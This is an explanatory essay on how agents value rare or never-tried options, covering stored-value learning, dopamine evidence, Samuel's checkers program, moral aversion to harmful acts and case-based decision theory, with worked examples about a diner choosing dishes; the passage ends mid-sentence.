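# How agents grade rare or unprecedented choices: stored values, similar cases and imagined outcomes

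## How an agent can put a value on something it has only imagined

In psychology, economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a rat or a program that plays a board game. Agents do a great deal out of habit, but some can also deliberate, which means working out what an action would lead to before taking it. Deliberation is only useful if the agent can tell a good imagined outcome from a bad one. Explaining where that judgement comes from is an old problem in the study of decisions, and it is hardest when the agent has rarely or never experienced the outcome.

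### Propose, predict, grade

Suppose someone reading a restaurant menu sees lamb with apricots and chilli. She works out that the dish would probably be hot, quite sweet and rather heavy, then decides how much she would enjoy it. If she thinks she wouldn't enjoy it much, she considers another dish.

She proposed an option, predicted its outcome and graded that outcome, although the three steps take a second or two and feel like one. Each step can go wrong while the others go well. She may overlook the best dish on the menu, misjudge what she will be served, or predict the taste exactly and still be mistaken about whether she will like it.

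An agent can predict outcomes far outside its experience. The diner has never eaten lamb with apricots, but she can predict what the stew will be like because she knows lamb, apricots and chilli, and what stewing does to meat. A chess player can predict the board after a move nobody has ever played, because the rules determine where the pieces end up. No such rules determine how good an outcome is. Even if the diner knew everything in the stew, she would still need a liking for something in it to judge whether it was good to her. She could have been born with that liking, as most infants are born with a liking for sugar, or learned it from earlier meals.

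*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes a program trained to cross a grid with a cliff along one edge. The program gained 50 points for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for falling off the cliff and 1 for every other step. It could predict which square each step would take it to, and it learned from experience how good the squares were. Late in training, it had learned sensible values for the squares near its usual route, but not for distant squares that it rarely or never visited, although it could predict a step onto one of them as well as any other step.

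Imagining more outcomes does not by itself give an agent a way to value them. Dreamer, introduced in *Dream to Control* (2019), learns from recorded experience how its surroundings behave, then practises on imagined sequences of events without carrying out the actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the later versions the same way, with one component that proposes actions, another that predicts what follows, and a third that estimates how good the predicted situations are. But the points Dreamer collects in these imagined sequences are also predictions, made by a component that learned from points the system really received. The imagined practice therefore makes fuller use of that evidence without adding any new evidence about what is good.

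### Terms

The part of an agent that does the grading is its *evaluator*, which machine-learning papers often call a critic. It learns from *reward*, the good or bad result that the agent actually receives, such as the pleasure of a meal, a food pellet or a won game. It produces a *value*, an estimate of how much reward an option or situation will bring, including reward that comes later. For example, giving up a piece in checkers brings no immediate reward, but the move can still have a high value if it helps the player win later.

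An evaluator can store what it has learned in different forms. The simplest is a *value table*, which lists a separate value for each option or situation, with no links between entries. Ten bad oysters lower the value for oysters but don't change the value for mussels. An agent can instead store *cases* (memory researchers call them "episodes"), each recording a situation, what the agent did and how it turned out. A *similarity function* then determines how much each case counts toward the current choice. An evaluator can also use a *learned function*, a rule fitted to experience that calculates an option's value from its *features*, the properties that different options share, such as sweetness or price. This function can value any option whose features the agent knows, including options it has never tried.

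A *world model* is the agent's knowledge of what leads to what. For a rat in front of a lever, it includes the fact that pressing the lever produces cheese. Daw, in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, separates this from knowledge of how much the cheese is currently worth to the rat. A choice is *model-based* if the agent combines the two when it chooses, predicting the outcome and then valuing it, and *model-free* if the agent skips the prediction and uses a value it stored earlier.

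A purely model-free rat should keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, because it learned the value of pressing when it was hungry. Daw reports that rats trained on a lever for a very long time do this in some experiments, while in other conditions rats take the food's current worth into account. Model-free learning is hard because the agent must compress long chains of consequences into one number, but choosing afterwards is easy. A model-based agent has to learn only single steps and their rewards, but it must string the steps together every time it decides.

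The usual formula for the value of an option keeps prediction and grade apart. In the notation that Jensen uses, the value Q of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here the prediction is entirely in p, the probability that the action leads to a next situation s′. The grade comes from r, the average immediate reward for the action, and V, the value of s′. The sum runs over all possible next situations, and the factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less.

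Suppose a step loses the agent 1 point and leads with probability 0.7 to a situation worth 10 and with probability 0.3 to one worth −5. With γ set to 1, the step is worth −1 + 7 − 1.5 = 4.5. Now suppose the agent has never been in the second situation, so its table of values still holds the initial 0 for it. The agent then calculates −1 + 7 + 0 = 6, which is too high even though the probabilities are right. Model-based choice therefore needs an estimate of the unfamiliar outcome's value as well as its probability.

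### Rare is not the same as unprecedented

A *rare* option is one the agent has met only a few times, so it has little data on it. Say a diner's enjoyment of the same dish varies from visit to visit with a standard deviation of 2 points, because cooks and appetites vary. If the visits are independent, the average over n meals has a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of 2 divided by the square root of n. That is about 0.45 points after 20 meals, 0.9 after 5 meals, and 2 after a single meal. She is also least able to check the one-meal figure, because a single score doesn't show how much her enjoyment of the dish varies.

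With an *unprecedented* option, one that the agent has never met, n is zero and the formula no longer works. The agent's average for a rare dish is very noisy, but more meals would make it more precise. It has no average for an untried dish, so any number it uses has to come from somewhere other than that dish's own record.

Whether an outcome is unprecedented depends partly on how the agent describes it. An exact arrangement of pieces on a checkers board may never have occurred before, even though being two pieces ahead with few left is a familiar situation. An agent that values boards by their piece count can therefore treat this one as familiar, whereas a table of exact arrangements would have no entry for it.

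### A checkers program that learned in two ways

An early computer program had to deal with both kinds of outcome. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes experiments with a program that learned to play checkers on an IBM 704. The program used the rules to predict the board after each of its legal moves, then after each of the opponent's replies, and so on. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and could look up to 20 ahead when captures were imminent. The search seldom reached the end of the game, so the program scored the boards where the search stopped. It then carried those scores back to the current board, assuming that it would choose the highest score on its own turns and the opponent would choose the lowest.

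The program could predict positions exactly, apart from the opponent's choices, but it had to learn how to grade them. Its score was a weighted sum of features of the board: who had more pieces, who had more freedom to move, and who held the centre. Samuel set one term by hand instead of letting the program learn it, so that having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. He noted that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. The rules and the look-ahead would not need to change.

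In the method he called rote learning, the program saved the positions it met in play, each with the score that the search had carried back to it. When a later search reached a saved position, the program used the saved score, which made the search both faster and deeper. A score saved after a three-move search already took in three further moves, so a three-move search that ended on a saved position looked six moves ahead in effect, and the program could then save that better score. The scores came from a formula with four features, improved by search, rather than from a count of games won and lost. He had chosen the formula's weights beforehand by comparing the program's preferences with moves from published games.

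Storage was scarce, so the program also deleted saved positions that grew too old. A position's age increased over time but was halved each time the program used it, so the positions that seldom came up were deleted.

The store grew to more than 53,000 positions. According to a note to an online reprint of the paper, there are roughly 500 billion billion possible positions, so the store held about one in every ten million billion. Even so, the program learned to play a very good opening and to recognise most won and lost endings many moves in advance, though its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated the program a better-than-average novice and estimated that improving its middle game significantly would take at least 20 times as many positions, or over a million.

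For positions outside any store, he tried a second method, learning by generalization. The program adjusted its scoring formula and kept no positions from earlier games. Besides the fixed term for pieces, the formula used 16 features at a time from a list of 38. After each move, the program compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the earlier score was too low, the program gave more weight to features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. If the earlier score was too high, it did the reverse. It moved features that proved uninformative to the back of the list and replaced them with others.

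A footnote in the paper describes a risk in this procedure. The program learned to make its scores agree with its own later scores, but a formula that only counted the squares on the board would do this perfectly while measuring nothing about the play. The fixed term for pieces ruled out such a formula, and agreement between scores was useful only because that term already had a known connection with winning.

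After 28 games, the formula-learning program was close to what observers described as a better-than-average player. Its strengths were nearly the reverse of the rote learner's. It soon played a good middle game, but its openings tended to be weak, and it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner, which requires exact technique. Samuel concluded that rote learning helps most when results are long delayed or the situation demands a specialised technique, and that generalization helps most when there are very many possible arrangements and consequences arrive soon.

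The comparison is rough. The two programs scored boards with different sets of features, the ratings of their play were informal, and he warned that the series of games was too short to prove that the learning was stable. Still, the pattern is easy to explain. Every game of checkers starts from the same position, so openings recur and a store of them is useful. By the middle game nearly every board is new, and a store can't help with a board it doesn't contain.

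### Four dishes

A smaller example has the same structure as checkers but is easier to calculate by hand. A person describes dishes by two features, spice and sweetness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. After every meal she scores the dish from −10 to 10, and that score is her reward.

| Dish | Spice | Sweetness | Meals so far | Score at each meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 6 |
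| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 8 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | none |

To keep the arithmetic simple, she gives a dish the same score every time she eats it. She has eaten 26 meals, and each one is a case. Dish A is familiar. Dish C is rare, since she has eaten it on only one evening, but its score of 8 is the highest in the table. Dish D is unprecedented. She has eaten food as spicy (dish B) and food as sweet (dish C), but never food that was both.

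She knows exactly what D would be like, 0.8 on both scales, but not what grade to give it. The grade depends on whether she uses stored values, similar cases, a general rule or a worked-out prediction, or accepts the view that some outcomes cannot be graded in advance.

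## First view: experience leaves a stored value for each option

One answer is that the agent has already graded its options through experience. Each time it takes an option, it adjusts a single stored number for that option. When it next has to choose, it compares the numbers for the available options and takes the option with the highest. The diner would not need to recall any particular meal or imagine the next one.

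Choosing by stored values takes little computation. To compare every route five steps long, an agent that can move in four directions would have to imagine 4⁵ = 1,024 routes, whereas an agent with stored values reads four numbers. It needs no world model, so a bad one can't mislead it, and it needs no memory of past occasions beyond the numbers themselves. In *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning*, Blakeman and Mareschal (2019) add the advantage that a table's entries aren't linked, so learning about one option cannot disturb what the agent has learned about another.

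### How a stored value changes

The usual rule for adjusting a stored value is

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the stored value, r is the reward the agent has just received, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each new reward moves the value. The difference r − V is the *reward prediction error*, which is positive when an outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. In an example from Cushman (2013), which applies this theory to moral judgement, an agent expects a reward of 1.3 from an action and receives 2.0. The error is 0.7, and the agent raises the action's stored value by part of that, to 1.5.

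The diner scored dish B 6 at each of five meals. If the dish's value starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the first meal moves it to 0 + 0.5 × (6 − 0) = 3. The second moves it to 3 + 0.5 × (6 − 3) = 4.5, and the next three to 5.25, 5.63 and 5.81. Each meal closes half of the remaining gap, so with enough meals the value gets arbitrarily close to 6.

The rule also works when rewards vary. Cushman describes a choice that gives a reward of 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Its stored value hovers around 0.5, although the agent keeps no list of past rewards. A lower learning rate makes the stored value steadier but slower to change. If the diner's enjoyment of a dish varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, a value updated with α = 0.5 eventually fluctuates around her true average with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Lowering α to 0.1 cuts that to about 0.5, but the starting value then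 still has 59% of the weight after five meals. A fixed learning rate also gives recent meals more weight than old ones, which helps if the restaurant changes its cook.

Many rewards arrive long after the choice that earned them, so the agent treats reaching a situation with a good stored value as a reward in itself. Suppose an agent walking down a corridor gets 10 points for stepping through the last door and nothing for earlier steps, with α = 0.5 and no discount for delay. After the first trip, the last step has a value of 5. On the second trip, the step before it leads to a situation worth 5, so its value rises from 0 to 2.5, while the last step rises to 7.5. On the third trip, the step before those two rises from 0 to 1.25. The value spreads back one step per trip until it covers the whole corridor. Cushman remarks that such an agent knows that a move feels good but not why.

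### Evidence from dopamine

The best biological evidence for the rule comes from dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine into areas involved in learning and choosing actions. In experiments that Cushman reviews, researchers gave monkeys juice after a visual cue and recorded from these neurons. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived and not at the cue. Once the monkeys had learned that the cue predicted juice, the neurons fired at the cue and stopped responding to the juice. A reward prediction error would behave the same way. If V is 0 when juice worth 1 arrives, the error is 1. Once V has risen to 1, the juice produces no error, and the positive error occurs at the cue, which signals that juice is coming.

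The monkeys did not have to do anything to get the juice, so these recordings alone don't show that the signal changes how an animal acts. More direct evidence comes from experiments in rodents. When researchers stimulated dopamine pathways just after an action, the animals performed that action more often when they were in the same situation again.

The theory only partly matches the brain. Daw writes that its predictions are so precise that experiments have repeatedly falsified it. He suspects that it is more limited than wrong. Dopamine neurons reach many parts of the brain, but the theory mainly concerns two of those parts, both in the striatum, a region beneath the cortex. It explains habits well, but it can't explain behaviour in which an animal considers what its action will produce.

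### What the table returns for an untried option

The rule needs a first value to adjust, and experience can't supply it. Programmers often choose 0, as Blakeman and Mareschal did for the stored values in their program. They can also be optimistic and choose the top of the scale. With α = 0.5, the diner's 26 meals would leave her with these values:

| Dish | Meals so far | Score at each meal | Value if all start at 0 | Value if all start at 10 |
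|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.81 | 6.13 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| D | 0 | none | 0 | 10 |

The starting value makes no visible difference to A and very little to B, but it has half the weight in C's value and is the whole of D's. If everything starts at 0, C ranks equal with A in the table, although C is the best thing she has eaten. She could avoid that by storing a plain average, which would give C a value of 8 straight away, but D would still need a starting value.

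The diner knows that D is spicy and sweet, but the table doesn't use this information. It would give the same number, whether 0 or 10, to anything she hadn't tried, so neither number is a judgement about D.

Optimistic starting values are useful because they make an agent try things. Suppose all the values start at 0 and the diner always orders the dish with the highest value. If she happens to begin with A and scores it 4, its value rises to 2. The other dishes are still at 0, so she orders A every night from then on. If everything starts at 10 instead, her first meal of A lowers its value to 7, so she next orders one of the dishes still at 10. B then falls to 8 and C to 9, and on the fourth evening she orders D. The optimism wears off as the values approach her real scores.

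Optimism only makes sense if trying things is quick and safe. With 1,000 dishes on the menu, she would try all of them before repeating any that had scored below 10. Blakeman and Mareschal note that a table needs more experience and more storage as the number of options grows. Optimism is also dangerous for someone picking wild mushrooms, because it leads her to try poisonous species. An agent could use the options it has tried to predict the value of a new one, but it would then need more than a separate entry for each option.

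People can also store a value for an option without trying it themselves. Cushman cites experiments in which people chose one option, got nothing, and then learned that the other would have paid. Error signals in the striatum tracked both the real reward and the missed one, and the size of each signal predicted what people chose next. Watching other people's rewards seems to have a similar effect, though the signals are weaker. The diner could therefore get a value for D from a friend who has eaten it, but this doesn't help if nobody has.

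### Are human preferences stored values?

A much bolder claim is that human preferences in general come largely from an evaluator that learns this way. "Value" would then mean almost the same thing for a person as for a learning program. The main difference is that the human evaluator can attach its estimates to very abstract ideas. When someone says she values freedom, her idea of freedom would trigger the same kind of dopamine response as a cue for juice. Useful steps in a task, such as breaking a problem into pieces, would also acquire value through the same learning process.

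On this proposal, the same evaluator also grades imagined outcomes. A person predicts what a plan would lead to, and the evaluator estimates how good that would be. She doesn't have to predict every step up to the final reward, just as a chess player can judge a position a few moves ahead without working out the rest of the game.

The evidence fits this proposal but is mostly indirect. Brain scans show similar activity when people receive money and when they receive social approval, but the scans measure blood oxygen rather than dopamine. Precise recordings of dopamine come mainly from animals waiting a few seconds for food or drink.

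Another worry is that an agent with such an evaluator could reward itself by daydreaming. The proposal therefore requires real rewards and punishments to have a stronger effect than imagined ones. Someone who spends the afternoon picturing dinner is still hungry in the evening, so her evaluator should learn to give daydreaming a lower value.

Heroin is a harder case because it would reward almost anyone strongly, yet most people who have never tried it don't want it. Their preferences therefore can't simply be whatever their reward system responds to. One explanation is that a lifetime of rewards has trained habits of choosing, which carry over to heroin even though the reward system would respond very differently if the person took it. If so, someone who copied only a person's reward circuitry would miss part of what that person wants.

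A defender of the proposal can reply that people who refuse heroin usually think about what comes after it. They imagine withdrawal, stealing and losing everything else they care about, and the evaluator grades all of that very badly. Someone who thinks only of the high may well decide to take the drug. The evaluator also trained the habits, so it still largely determines what people do, except when old habits cause mistakes in new situations.

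This is a good reply for people who do think about the consequences, but it substantially weakens the view that experience leaves a stored value for each option. These people have never taken heroin, so their low grade for it can't be a stored value learned from taking it. They predict that heroin leads to sickness and poverty, which they already know are bad. The stored values belong to those familiar outcomes, and people need a world model to connect them with the new option.

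### Moral judgement and kinds of action

Stored values could also be attached to broad kinds of action, which would let them cover acts a person has never performed. Cushman uses this idea to explain a puzzle about moral judgement. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. Most people approve of flipping the switch and few approve of pushing, although either way one person dies instead of five.

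Cushman suggests that people evaluate these cases in two ways. They can predict the outcomes, in which case one death is better than five in both versions. They can also rely on the value that past experience has given the action. Pushing people has usually led to tears and punishment, starting in the playground, so it has a negative stored value, while flipping a switch has no such history. The stored value depends on the situation as well as the movement, since swinging a hammer at a nail has had very different results from swinging it at a shin.

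Nearly everyone has pushed another child, and the value they learned for pushing can carry over to an act hardly anyone has done, such as pushing a stranger off a bridge. For acts such as shooting someone, films and warnings can take the place of personal experience.

If harmful acts have stored values of their own, people should dislike performing them even when they know that no harm will follow. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this with 108 participants. One group performed five pretend acts of violence, including hitting a man's shin with a hammer while he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg, firing a replica handgun in his face, and smacking a realistic baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third group made similar but harmless movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail. Before each violent act, the experimenter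 explained that it was pretend and nobody would get hurt, then left the participant to think about it for a minute.

The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, calculated from blood pressure and the heart's output. It rises when blood vessels constrict, and it tends to rise under unpleasant stress. In the minute before the act, it averaged 75 units above its resting level in people about to perform the violence, 34 in people about to watch it, and 29 in people about to do something harmless. The difference was present even before the first act, when the averages were 90, 31 and 30.

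Someone upset only by the thought of an injured victim should react as strongly to watching a harmful act as to performing it, since the outcome for the victim is the same. Cushman and colleagues therefore concluded that people are averse to the act itself as well as to its outcome. However, they had to exclude 33 people from the analysis of physical reactions because of equipment faults, experimenter errors or implausible readings. People who performed the acts also didn't report feeling reliably worse afterwards than people who watched. And the experiment can't show that past rewards and punishments produced the aversion.

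Cushman and colleagues point out that, on this view, a new way of hurting people may start with almost no stored negative value, however much its victims suffer. For example, signing a torture order or pressing the button that releases a bomb does foreseeable harm, but neither movement looks or feels like hitting someone.

Ayars (2016) doubts that stored values can explain moral judgement on their own. People learn to find many actions unpleasant without thinking them wrong. There is also little evidence for one of the theory's central predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgements. Cushman himself accepts that some aversions, such as the aversion to sibling incest, are at least partly inborn.

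### When a stored value should give way

If people and animals can use both stored values and predictions, something has to determine which one guides a choice. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain tracks how uncertain each method is about an option's value and uses the more certain one. Uncertainty here means not knowing an option's true value, which is different from risk. A gambler can know exactly what a roulette bet is worth on average without knowing whether it will win.

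Stored values are least reliable when they rest on little experience. In the corridor, the value of the last door spread back to earlier choices by only one step per trip. An agent with a world model can work out what every earlier step is worth as soon as it learns what is behind that door. In simulations by Daw and colleagues, the two methods' estimates began equally uncertain, but early in training the predicted values were more certain than the stored ones. But prediction introduces errors that reading a stored value does not, because working through a long chain of steps takes effort and the agent has to approximate.

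After long training, the simulated animal therefore relied on the stored value when deciding whether to press a lever, which came two steps before the food. It still relied on prediction for the final step of going to the food tray. It also kept relying on prediction when it had to learn two actions for two different foods, which gave it less experience with each action.

Experiments with rats show much the same pattern. After training, researchers put the rats off the food by letting them eat their fill or by pairing it with illness. They then test whether the rats still press a lever for it, delivering no food during the test so that the rats can't learn anything new from it. Rats with long training on a single action keep pressing. Moderately trained rats press less, and so do heavily trained rats that learned two actions for two foods. Daw and colleagues consider the rat evidence on the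 final step less persuasive, and they intend their model to reproduce the pattern of results rather than exact numbers.

By this rule, the diner should trust her stored value for A, be wary of the one for C, and ignore the one for D, which is only a starting value. Daw and colleagues add that uncertainty might be a reason to try an option, in case it has rewards the agent hasn't discovered. But the rule gives her no way to grade D before she tries it. The rats could tell what the food they predicted was worth because they had eaten it before, whereas the diner has no such experience of D.

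### Which rows the table has

So far, the diner's table has had one row for each dish, but she could divide the menu differently. If she keeps one row for spicy food and another for everything else, D shares a row with B and gets a value of 5.81. If she divides the menu by sweetness, D shares a row with C and gets 4. If D has its own row, it gets 0. All three values come from the same 26 meals, starting value and update rule, so she can't use any of these to choose between the divisions.

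In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that such divisions already carry values. She imagines Masha, who grew up following Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she keeps meat and dairy apart, but she still plans lunch by asking herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she had instead asked whether to have something spicy, she might have eaten a different lunch.

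Aronowitz argues that people's divisions reflect more than what they want. A robot's divisions would reflect only what it wants if its designer first decided that it should escape from mazes, then worked out the most useful way for it to divide up a maze. Some human divisions are widely shared, such as treating a move from indoors to outdoors as the start of a new event. Others may come from language. In an experiment she cites, French speakers watching videos tended to mark a new event when the direction of motion changed, while German speakers didn't, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. Masha's division comes from her own past, though Aronowitz knows of no experiment on leftover values of this kind. It makes sense that old divisions persist, since redrawing them all whenever one's values change would be a lot of work.

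Aronowitz concludes that the divisions are part of what a person values, which makes Masha ambivalent about mixing meat and dairy. One could also say that Masha has an old habit of asking an unhelpful question. Either way, a poor division can lead an agent with otherwise clear values to choose badly. In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza is buying windows and wants to protect birds. He divides the windows into single-pane and double-pane and chooses double, which is slightly safer for birds on average. He knows that the coating on the glass matters much more, but he doesn't use it to divide his options. Buying more windows would only make his two averages more accurate, because the update rule changes the values in the rows but not the rows themselves.

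## Second view: new options are graded by similar past cases

An agent that keeps its cases doesn't have to divide its options into rows beforehand. The diner can remember all 26 meals and, when she sees dish D on the menu, consider which were most like it. Her meals of B were as spicy as D and her meal of C was as sweet, so they count for a lot. Her meals of A were neither, so each counts for less. She then grades D by how much she enjoyed those meals.

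The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1748 that "from causes which appear similar we expect similar effects". Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, turned this idea into a formula for making choices. Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson (2015), in *An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making*, trace the modern theory to Hume's remark.

### Choosing without states or probabilities

Expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under uncertainty, starts from a list of possible states of the world. The agent gives each state a probability and works out what each option would bring in each state. Grosskopf and her co-authors describe a manager who could not do this when hiring a computer technician. She would have to imagine everything that could happen after she hired each applicant. One applicant, for example, might be going through a painful divorce and arrive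 late every day. Even after hiring someone, she might never find out whether she had chosen the best person.

If the applicants bring references, though, the manager can use their past jobs as cases. Suppose Betty and Bob have equally good references, but Betty's comes from a job running a large company's network and Bob's from a job designing web pages. The manager needs someone to run a network, so Betty's past success counts for more.

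Case-based decision theory calculates the value of an option *a* as

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r)

Here p is the problem the agent faces now. Each case in memory consists of a past problem q, the option the agent chose in it, and the result r. The utility u(r), which corresponds to reward, is how good that result was for the agent. The similarity s(p, q) is higher the more the past problem resembles the present one. The sum runs over all the cases in which the agent chose *a*, and the agent takes the option with the highest total.

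The formula needs only results that the agent has experienced or heard about, not probabilities or a prediction of what will happen. Economists who work on the theory recommend it for situations in which nobody could sensibly list the possible states, not as a replacement for expected utility theory.

### The aspiration level

Since the formula adds up results, an option's grade depends on which result counts as zero. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) calls this neutral result the agent's *aspiration level*. Results above it count in favour of an option, and results below it count against.

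The aspiration level alone can determine what the diner orders. If she regards every dinner as the same kind of problem, all similarities are 1, and the total for a dish is the number of times she has eaten it multiplied by the difference between its score and her aspiration level.

| Aspiration level | A | B | C | D | She orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 30 | 8 | 0 | A |
| 5 | −20 | 5 | 3 | 0 | B |
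| 7 | −60 | −5 | 1 | 0 | C |
| 9 | −100 | −15 | −1 | 0 | D |

With an aspiration level of 0, she orders A, which adds another 4 to A's total, so she orders it again every night after that. Economists call this *satisficing*, or settling for a good enough option without looking for the best one. A higher aspiration level makes her harder to satisfy. She tries D only when everything else has disappointed her, much as an agent with optimistic starting values does.

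Aspirations can also change. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people come to expect results like those they have had before, and they report that some ways of adjusting the aspiration level eventually lead to the best choice when the same problem recurs. But D's total is 0 in every row of the table because she has no cases of it. Like a table of stored values, the original theory therefore can't rank new options against each other. She could use it to decide when to try something new, but if there were five new dishes on the menu, she would have to pick one at random.

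### Borrowing from similar options

Gilboa and Schmeidler recognised this problem in the 1997 paper. In their example, Ms. A is considering buying a house in a neighbourhood where she once owned a different one. The original formula leaves out that experience because she has never bought this house. It therefore predicts that she is as likely to buy there as in a neighbourhood she doesn't know. Similarly, when a shopper sees a new product from a familiar producer, the formula leaves out the shopper's experience with that producer's other products. The problem is worst when options lie on a continuous scale. Someone deciding what price to ask for a car has tried very few of the possible prices, but learns something about each price from offers at nearby ones.

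Their solution is to compare options as well as problems:

U(a) = Σ s((p, a), (q, b)) u(r)

The sum now runs over every case in memory, whatever option *b* the agent chose. The function compares each option together with its situation because the two can't always be compared separately. Driving on the left in New York is similar to driving on the right in London, although the cities and the sides of the road both differ.

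Gilboa and Schmeidler then asked what conditions, or axioms, a person's choices must meet for this formula to describe them. They imagined someone who remembers a fixed set of past choices and considered how she would rank her present options if those choices had turned out differently. She must always have a consistent ranking, small changes in the remembered results must not suddenly reverse a clear preference, and she must be indifferent between her options if every result was neutral.

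The most important axiom is additivity. Suppose she would prefer *a* to *b* after one set of results, and also after another. If the results had instead been the sum of those two sets, case by case, she must still prefer *a*, because each set is evidence for *a* and so the two together should be too.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that if her choices satisfy these axioms and a technical one, she chooses as if she had a similarity function and used the formula. An observer could in principle work out the function from her choices. They don't claim that rationality requires additivity, and they accept that additivity sometimes fails. With four or more options, the technical axiom also rules out someone who always ranks selling 200 shares between selling 100 and selling 300, even though that is a sensible way to rank them.

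### Grading dish D

The diner can now grade D by using its similarity to A, B and C. Suppose the similarity between two dishes is exp(−distance/0.6), where distance is measured in a straight line on a chart of spice against sweetness. Identical dishes have a similarity of 1. B and C are both 0.6 away from D, so each has a similarity of 0.368. A is 0.849 away and has a similarity of 0.243.

If each dish counts as one case, D's total is 0.243 × 4 + 0.368 × 6 + 0.368 × 8 = 6.1. If each meal counts as one case, the sum includes all 20 meals of A and all 5 of B, and D's total is 33.4. That can't predict how much she will enjoy D, because her scale stops at 10. A sum can rank options, but it has no fixed relation to the scale of the rewards.

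To get a grade on her own scale, she can divide each sum by the total similarity of the cases in it, which gives a similarity-weighted average. D's average is 6.3 if each dish is a case and 4.7 if each meal is. The same four calculations for every dish, with an aspiration level of 0, give:

| Dish | Sum, one case per dish | Average, one case per dish | Sum, one case per meal | Average, one case per meal |
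|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.2 | 5.3 | 94.0 | 4.2 |
| B | 9.4 | 5.8 | 61.4 | 4.9 |
| C | 10.9 | 6.8 | 44.7 | 4.7 |
| D | 6.1 | 6.3 | 33.4 | 4.7 |

If each dish is a case, she would order C. If each meal is a case, she would order A by the sum and B by the average. D comes last by both sums and second by both averages. Her memories and similarity function stay the same, so her choice depends on what she counts as a case and whether she sums or averages.

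The sums favour A because she has eaten it far more than anything else and every meal she has eaten scored above 0, so each one raises the total. Familiar dishes therefore score well partly because she has eaten them often. Setting the neutral score at 5 would move D from last place to second in the third column of numbers. Averages avoid this problem but don't show how much evidence there is, since one meal and a hundred identical meals give the same average.

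Twenty identical meals of A make her very sure that A is a 4, but she is unsure about D mostly because she doesn't know how much it differs from A, and eating A again won't tell her. This is a good argument against counting every meal in full, so it favours 6.3 over 4.7. *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, 2020) makes a related point about predicting outcomes. If an action has led to the same outcome 100 times, people are nearly certain that it will do so again, and another 100 cases add little. In the paper's model, the support from a set of cases therefore doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of cases.

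### Tests of the theory

Economists have run few experiments on case-based choice. Grosskopf and colleagues report that Ossadnik and colleagues (2013) found support for the theory in repeated decisions where people didn't know how the problem was structured. *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory* (Guilfoos and Pape, 2016) found that the theory could explain how overall levels of cooperation changed in an earlier experiment. People in that experiment repeatedly played a game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat.

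Grosskopf and colleagues tested single decisions by having 133 students at a Texas university act as a company that was the only seller in each of 30 unrelated markets. In each market, the students chose to produce 50, 100, 150 or 200 units. They saw four past cases, one for each amount, with the profit earned and five market conditions such as humidity or traffic. Symbols replaced the values of these conditions so that students couldn't rely on prior beliefs about, say, shopping in hot weather.

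The researchers measured similarity by the share of the five conditions on which a past case matched the current market. In one market, the four past profits were 2,380, 3,880, 5,580 and 4,240, and the cases matched on three, three, one and one conditions. Multiplying each profit by its similarity gives 1,428, 2,328, 1,116 and 848. The theory predicts that people will choose the amount that earned 3,880, although another earned 5,580.

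Among participants who knew the current market conditions but saw none of their profits until the end, the theory predicted choices better than random guessing for 32 out of 33 people, and it was right in more than half of the markets for 13 of them. A simpler rule, which copies the case with the highest profit and ignores similarity, beat guessing for 20 of the 33 and was right more than half the time for only 3. When participants saw their profit after each decision, the two did about equally well: the theory beat guessing for 31 out of 39 people, and the simpler rule did so for 34.

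The simpler rule can also be interpreted as averaging. There was only one case for each amount, so the similarity-weighted average of an amount's own cases is just its past profit, and someone who averaged this way would also copy the amount with the highest profit. The results with delayed feedback therefore favour summing over averaging, at least when there is one case per option.

But another rule fits almost as well, in which a person finds the most similar profitable case and uses profit only to break ties. Grosskopf and colleagues note that this rule and the theory predict the same choice in all but three of the markets, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Every amount also had a case of its own, so the experiment didn't test how people grade an option they have no cases of.

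These tests assume a particular similarity function. In *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable*, Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues (2017) instead measured similarity from people's choices. In the first of two experiments, 53 students in Rotterdam chose between two bets on Dutch property prices over the coming month, one on houses in South Holland and one on apartments in North Brabant. Before each choice, the researchers showed the student how fast prices had risen for other kinds of property, such as houses in Limburg. They varied these figures until the student had no preference between the bets.

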